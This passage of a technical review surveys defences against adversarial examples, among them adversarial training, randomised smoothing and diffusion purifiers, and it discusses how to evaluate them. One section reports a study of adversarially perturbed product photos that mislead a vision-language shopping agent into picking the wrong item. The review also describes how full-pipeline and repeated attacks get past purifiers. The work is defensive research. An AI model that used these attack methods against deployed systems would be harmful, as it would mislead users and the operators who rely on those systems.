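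Vaishnavi and colleagues found that the result depended on the training loss. They moved autoencoders to a fully connected classifier that had played no part in training, then ran PGD against the new pipeline, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST:

| Loss used to train the autoencoder | MNIST: clean | MNIST: PGD | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.6% | 22.5% |
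| Pixel loss | 98.2% | 82.2% | 88.4% | 28.7% |
| Both | 98.1% | 85.3% | 74.4% | 49.7% |

With the classification loss alone, the autoencoder's outputs no longer looked like digits or clothes. The new classifier could not classify them correctly, although the classifiers the autoencoder had trained with could. Adding the pixel loss kept the outputs close to ordinary images, which any classifier for the same task should recognise. It is unclear why Li and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder transferred well without a pixel loss.

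On CIFAR-10, even the combined loss failed to protect an unfamiliar classifier, and Li and colleagues did not test transfer on that dataset. These two studies therefore provide no evidence that an adversarially trained purifier for colour photographs stays robust when moved to a new classifier.

### The strength problem returns

The inner maximisation needs a value for ε, so the defender must again choose a training strength. Unlike the training of an ordinary denoising autoencoder, the maximisation covers every perturbation up to ε, so any image on which the pipeline resists all attacks at ε is also safe from weaker attacks. Training does not give this protection against attacks stronger than ε.

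Below ε, the argument holds only if the training attack really searches the whole range. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show what can happen when it doesn't. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 by several methods and tested them at five other strengths. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training attack | Test attack | ε = 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
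| PGD, ten steps | PGD | 70.5 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 30.3 | 17.0 |
| PGD, ten steps | FGSM | 70.9 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.2 | 91.3 | 58.1 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The FGSM-trained classifier did far better against FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to nearly zero at every strength. It had learned to resist steps of roughly one length, but not the perturbations in between. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and find that varying the step size during training helps prevent it. Epsilon overfitting is the closest counterpart in adversarial training to a denoiser tied to one attack strength.

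PGD training avoids that collapse, but robust accuracy still falls from 45.9% just above the training strength to 17.0% at about twice that strength.

Training at a higher ε is expensive in clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at four strengths. The table gives results for their own method, SORA, and for N-FGSM, an earlier method that adds random noise before a single attack step:

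| Training strength | N-FGSM: clean | N-FGSM: PGD | SORA: clean | SORA: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Each PGD figure appears to come from testing the classifier at the attack strength it was trained on: 4/255 in the first row, 8/255 in the second, 12/255 in the third and 16/255 in the last. Testing every classifier at the same strength would not explain why those trained on the weakest attacks score highest.

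In the table, raising the training strength from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 26 points with N-FGSM and 20 with SORA. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the N-FGSM classifier trained at 16/255 can't score above its clean accuracy of 61.2% under any attack. The one trained at 4/255 scores 66.4% under attack at 4/255. Training N-FGSM at 16/255 instead of 4/255 therefore loses at least five points when the attack is at 4/255.

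More aggressive training also brings diminishing returns at a fixed attack strength. With ε at 8/255, raising the largest training step from 1.5ε to 2ε increased SORA's robust accuracy from 45.7% to 48.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 84.0% to 79.8%. Raising the step again to 2.5ε lowered clean accuracy by another four points and added less than one point of robust accuracy.

These figures are for classifiers. A similar trade-off probably applies to adversarially trained purifiers, since they minimise the same kind of loss. But neither Li and colleagues nor Vaishnavi and colleagues tested their purifiers with PGD at strengths other than the one used in training, and there are few measurements of how such purifiers perform under a strength mismatch.

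### Checks that a claimed defence should pass

A defender should plot accuracy against ε, mark the training strength, and show separate curves for classifier-only and full-pipeline attacks. The classifier-only curve shows how accuracy changes with attack strength when the attacker ignores the purifier. The gap between the curves shows how much the defence relies on the attacker not targeting the purifier. A single accuracy figure at the training strength can hide both problems.

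The full-pipeline accuracy curve should never rise as ε increases, because a larger limit still permits every weaker perturbation. If it does rise, the attack has missed perturbations that would have succeeded. The jump from 38.2% to 91.3% in the FGSM test above is an example, and PGD confirmed that the classifier had no real robustness.

Accuracy should also fall towards zero when ε becomes very large. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the system gives every image the same answer, or guesses if it uses randomness. With ten equally common categories, it can then be right at most about 10% of the time. The MNIST autoencoder of Waghela and colleagues scored over 85% against FGSM at ε = 0.6 and 0.8, mainly because FGSM is a poor attack at such strengths.

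The same test applies to attacks that have no fixed ε. Li and colleagues' result of 82.7% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST is hard to interpret without a stated limit on perturbation size, since an unlimited attack should eventually succeed on almost every image. Vaishnavi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the perturbation's ℓ2 length was below 3.

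Finally, an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. When Kim and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 autoencoder at ε = 10/255, PGD examples computed on substitute networks reduced accuracy to between 45% and 49%, while PGD on the actual pipeline reduced it to 0.6%. This is the expected order and gives no sign of gradient masking. If the substitute attack had reduced accuracy more than the direct attack, the direct result would have overstated the pipeline's robustness, and even a high accuracy would not have been evidence of it.

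## Denoisers trained at every noise level: smoothing and diffusion

A defender who can't know the attack strength can control the total corruption instead. Before denoising, the defender adds Gaussian noise of a known σ to every input, so the denoiser receives x + δ + σn, where n is standard Gaussian noise. For an FGSM attack, the root-mean-square size of everything added to the clean image is about

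√(σ² + ε²)

With σ = 0.25, the total corruption is 0.250 at ε = 2/255, 0.252 at 8/255 and 0.258 at 16/255. Making the attack eight times as strong raises the total by only 3%, so a denoiser trained at that noise level still receives nearly the amount of corruption it was trained to remove.

Adding noise leaves the perturbation in the image, however. The one-number denoiser trained at σ = 0.5 multiplies its input by 0.8, so it keeps 80% of any perturbation. The one trained at σ = 1 halves the perturbation, but it also halves the signal. Adding noise deals with the mismatch in amount, but the defender still has to stop the rest of the perturbation from changing the label.

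### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, trained classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept an existing classifier f and put a denoiser g in front of it, which classifies each noisy copy as f(g(x + σn)). They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ.

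The vote comes with a guarantee, called a certificate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the winning label, and suppose p is above 1/2. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the move, the share with the winning label is

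Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This vote share stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier with the same p loses more votes, so the guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including full-pipeline attacks. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker found δ.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ attack can reach an ℓ2 length of ε√3072, so this radius covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to about ε = 1.5/255. Covering all of them at 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74:

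| σ | Radius if p = 0.9 | Radius if p = 0.99 | p needed for a radius of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.58 | within about 2 trillionths of 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 0.96 |

The defender can only estimate p by sampling. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993. At σ = 0.25 this gives a radius of at most 0.95, which is too small. At σ = 1 a p of 0.96 is enough, but this requires 96% of the copies to get the same label under noise whose standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white.

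Larger images make this harder. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, an ℓ∞ attack at only 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, and certifying that length with σ = 1 would require p to be within a billionth of 1. The certificate doesn't cover attacks beyond its radius, although the vote may well remain correct there. Attack strength therefore still matters, because the defender must choose a σ large enough to cover the attacks and small enough for the denoiser to recover the picture.

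### One model for every σ

Diffusion models removed the need for a separate denoiser at each σ. A diffusion model trains on images of the form

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

where the step number t runs from almost no noise to almost pure noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts n. Because it receives t, it isn't a blind denoiser, and one network can learn the right correction for every level.

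Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser for smoothing. Dividing the formula by √ᾱₜ gives x plus noise with

σ = √( (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ )

The defender chooses σ, finds the step with the matching ᾱₜ, multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱₜ and passes it to the network with that step number. If image and model use the same pixel scale, σ = 0.25 corresponds to ᾱₜ = 0.94. The network's noise estimate e then gives the clean image in one step:

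g = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · e ) / √ᾱₜ

The defender knows σ, unlike the attacker's ε, so the network can receive the correct step number.

### Diffusion purification and the choice of noise level

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which also adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure removes the noise in many small steps instead of one, and classifies a single purified image without a vote. It needs less computation than smoothing but provides no certificate.

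They proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as more noise is added. How close they get depends on σ. Suppose an observer knows both the clean image and the perturbation, and has to tell from one noisy copy whether the perturbation is there. If both cases are equally likely, the best guess is right with probability

Φ( ‖δ‖₂ / 2σ )

Suppose a perturbation of length 1.74 is added to an image half the time, followed by Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the clean image and the perturbation can tell whether it was added with over 99.9% accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 81% at σ = 1. Noise that looks far heavier than the perturbation can therefore leave it easy to detect, and attacks are designed to push in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

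Too much noise erases the image's content, and the reverse steps then lead to a plausible clean image of a different class. *NADD* calls this purification error. In one of its examples, the kind of diffusion model used in DiffPure begins to lose fine details of a panda photograph, such as a bamboo stick, at a noise level of 4, and at 16 the panda is no longer recognisable. No single noise level is therefore best at every attack strength, as with JPEG's quality setting.

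### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether diffusion purifiers remove perturbations. They suspected that the random noise mainly prevents the attacker from finding the best perturbation. To separate these effects, they gave the attacker the exact noise values the purifier would later use.

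The purifier in this test adds noise at the start (the forward process) and a little fresh noise at every denoising step (the reverse process). The attack was a full-pipeline PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 20 steps:

| Noise values known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward process only | 45.41% |
| Reverse process only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Most of the robustness disappeared when the attacker knew all the noise. Another purifier, which adds noise only at the start, lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers are weak at removing perturbations as such.

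The protection is still real, because an attacker usually can't know the noise in advance. Liu and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for 128 known sets of noise at once raised the loss much less than one computed for a single set. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw. But the protection depends on keeping the random numbers secret, and it weakens if the attacker can submit an image repeatedly. A perturbation that succeeds on one draw in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.

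Liu and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing averages over many noise draws, so its answer is almost deterministic, while DiffPure's answer comes from one draw. The average can be stable around a given input even if the classifier's response to each draw is not.

Randomness also makes purifiers hard to test. Liu and colleagues computed exact gradients through the whole pipeline and averaged them over ten draws. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 55.96%, compared with the 70.64% claimed in earlier work. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input, scored 40.97%, compared with an earlier claim of 90.10%.

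They also found a fault in the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It counted an adversarial image as successful after a single misclassification, which may have been due to chance. When they evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the most damaging one, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the PGD result.

### Training the diffusion model on attacks

If diffusion purifiers remove perturbations poorly, training them on perturbations should help. Liu and colleagues do this with adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which starts from an ordinary diffusion model and alternates between an attack and a training step. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail after one-step denoising. The training step then updates the diffusion model to recover the clean image from a mixture of Gaussian noise and this perturbation.

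A diffusion model expects Gaussian noise, so ADDT first changes the perturbation's values. It draws as many Gaussian values as the perturbation has entries, sorts both lists and replaces the smallest entry with the smallest Gaussian value, the next smallest with the next, and so on. The result, q, keeps the pattern of high and low values but has a Gaussian distribution. The noise for training is then

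√(1 − λ²) · n + λq

where λ controls the adversarial share. Without the sorting step, fine-tuning on ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations made the model worse at generating images.

The table gives robust accuracies before and after ADDT under full-pipeline PGD, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The first two purifiers use the same kind of diffusion model, but only the DDPM version adds fresh noise during the reverse steps.

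| Purifier | 20 steps, 10 draws: before | After | 200 steps, 20 draws: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 47.27% | 51.46% | 41.02% | 46.19% |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 43.16% | 47.85% | 36.23% | 41.11% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 55.96% | 62.11% | 48.93% | 55.76% |
| DDPM, ImageNet | 46.92% | 48.02% | 35.31% | 35.83% |

ADDT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four to seven points and changed clean accuracy by less than one. It also improved accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, which suggests that the model became better at removing perturbations. The gain on ImageNet was small and almost vanished under the longer attack. The longer attack also lowered every score, so the results with 20 steps overstate robustness. Testing 1,024 ImageNet images with the longer attack took about a week on eight graphics processors.

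ADDT reintroduces a training strength to diffusion purification. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.03 · √ᾱₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ), capped at 0.3. Below the cap, this is equivalent to adding a perturbation of root-mean-square size 0.03 to the clean image, on the model's pixel scale. They chose 0.03 because most adversarial perturbations are about that large. Values of 0.02 and 0.04 also improved the DDPM purifier, so the exact setting matters little within this range. All of the CIFAR-10 tests with ℓ∞ attacks used ε = 8/255, so they don't show whether the benefit carries over to much weaker or stronger attacks.

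### More noise with a pull towards the input

*NADD* tries to escape the choice between too little and too much noise. It adds noise up to a level of 16 in its CIFAR-10 experiments, then keeps the content by pulling each reverse step towards a target near the input. The target is

x′ + r · v/‖v‖₂

where v is a random Gaussian vector and r is a length drawn from a chosen range. All possible targets therefore lie in a ring around the input. Aiming at x′ itself, as GDMP does, can rebuild the perturbation because x′ may be an attacked image.

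The pull is strongest at high noise and stops at a chosen noise level, after which the diffusion model denoises without it. When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier reconstructed the perturbation. Stopping earlier removed more of the perturbation but lowered clean accuracy. The best compromise was a stopping level of 0.434 against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, and 0.585 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The defender again needs a higher setting for what is probably the larger perturbation. Raising the initial noise made little difference to clean accuracy, so the stopping level seems to control much of what the noise level controls in DiffPure.

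On ImageNet, *NADD* reports 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy against AutoAttack with ε = 4/255 on 512 images. Purifying an image took 1.08 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier method that ran the diffusion process eight times. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with ADDT's ImageNet scores, which came from PGD and a different classifier.

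On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, *NADD* scored 59.52% against 200-step PGD averaged over 20 draws, but 71.09% against AutoAttack, which should be at least as strong. Adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison scored about three to four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The fault that Liu and colleagues found in AutoAttack could have caused *NADD*'s higher score. If it affected these tests, the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well.

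### Purification with the randomness fixed

*PurSAMERE* gains no advantage from secret noise. Its purifier draws a set of noise samples once and uses them for every input, and the attacker knows them. The evaluation doesn't need to average over draws, so it takes less compute and avoids the uncertainty that random purifiers create.

The method searches for a nearby image that a denoiser would leave roughly where it is. For a candidate image x, it adds noise, applies the best denoiser for that σ and measures how far the result is from x:

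R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − E[x | x + σn]‖²

The method computes the inner expectation, which is the conditional mean, from a learned score using Tweedie's formula. A low R suggests that x lies near a peak in the density of natural images, where classifiers tend to be more reliable. The purifier minimises R within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the input. It also requires R to stay low when the candidate changes slightly, because errors in the learned score can create narrow false minima.

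*PurSAMERE* reports significantly better robustness than earlier purifiers under strong attacks, with all randomness fixed and known to the attacker. This is a fairer test of how well a purifier removes perturbations than one where unknown noise can hinder the attack, though the paper acknowledges that it is harsher than most real attacks. Fixing the noise doesn't rule out gradient masking.

The search distance is also a setting tied to attack strength. If the perturbation is longer than this distance, the clean image lies outside the purifier's search region. The purifier may still find an image with the right label, but it can't restore the original. A larger distance would cover stronger attacks but also allow larger changes to clean images.

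### A noise level for each input

SSNI, a recent diffusion purifier, estimates a suitable noise level for each input instead of using one level for all. Ideally, it would add little noise to clean images and more to heavily attacked ones.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this idea on a vision-language model that shops online. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a web page with five products and has to pick the one it was asked for. The attacker changes the photograph of a wrong product by up to ε = 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. In the main tests, the attacks ignored the purifier. Each attack score counts the most damaging of several perturbations on each of 60 pages. Noise levels are fractions of the diffusion model's full range:

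| Noise level | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.048 | 1.5 points | 33.3% |
| Estimated by SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% |
| Fixed at 0.175 | 2.5 points | 75.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |

A fixed noise level gave 18.3 points more accuracy under attack than SSNI's estimates when both lost the same amount of clean accuracy. The 95% interval for this gap is wide, from 8.3 to 30.0 points, because the test used only 60 pages, but Lin and colleagues found a gap of 17.9 points on 273 other pages.

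SSNI's estimates were too low, averaging 0.048 on the attacked pages. SSNI still did much better than a fixed level of 0.048, so varying the noise had some value. On the attacked photograph, smooth, low-frequency perturbations raised the estimate by only 0.0008, about 1%, from a clean average of 0.078. Lin and colleagues explain that the estimator treats such perturbations as ordinary image content. These perturbations are easy to see, unlike the tiny ones that disrupted AdvFilter's mixing network, so a larger perturbation isn't necessarily easier for a purifier to measure.

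SSNI did better on the small perturbations it was designed for. When Lin and colleagues attacked photographs containing text at ε = 8/255, the model's accuracy was 84.7% with SSNI and 22.8% without a defence. The two tasks differ, so the change in ε may not fully explain the difference in SSNI's performance.

A fixed noise level is also vulnerable to full-pipeline attacks. When the attacker optimised through the purifier, accuracy with the fixed level of 0.2 fell from 85.0% to 50.8%. Lin and colleagues treat 50.8% as an upper limit on its robustness, since a stronger attack could lower accuracy further.

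### Denoising without adding noise

The radio-signal defence in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* uses a related generative method but omits the added noise. Its network trains by flow matching on mixtures of a clean signal x and Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · n

The network receives xₜ and t and predicts x. The training loss compares the velocity implied by this prediction, (prediction − xₜ)/(1 − t), with the true velocity, x − n. Dividing by 1 − t gives prediction errors more weight when xₜ is nearly clean.

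At test time, the defender passes the attacked signal directly to the network with the start time t fixed at 0.85. In training, the network's input at t = 0.85 was a signal scaled to 85% of its size, plus Gaussian noise. The attacked signal is at full size and contains an adversarial perturbation instead of Gaussian noise, so the defence loses the close match between training and test inputs that adding noise would provide.

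The table shows accuracy in per cent at four start times, where an earlier start means a larger correction. The signals have 24 modulation types, which are different ways of encoding information in a radio wave:

| Start time | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 46.7 |
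| 0.90 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 49.3 |

Using a start time of 0.85 for every signal scores 2.7 points below the best start time at each of the two PGD strengths. Changing to 0.75 would lower the score on clean signals by over 26 points. For this defence, damage to clean signals is a much bigger concern than a slightly wrong setting for a PGD attack.

AutoAttack did less damage than PGD at the same ε when the start time was 0.85, perhaps because the denoiser more easily disrupts perturbations tuned closely to the classifier. An attack that is stronger against the classifier alone may therefore be weaker against the whole pipeline.

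The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training of the classifier. It also did better on attacks that the adversarial training had not included. Against the strongest DeepFool attack tested, accuracy was 60.1% with the denoiser and 30.2% with adversarial training. But the study reports no attack computed through the denoiser, which is differentiable and uses no randomness when it runs, like the HGD purifier that ordinary PGD defeated in 2018.
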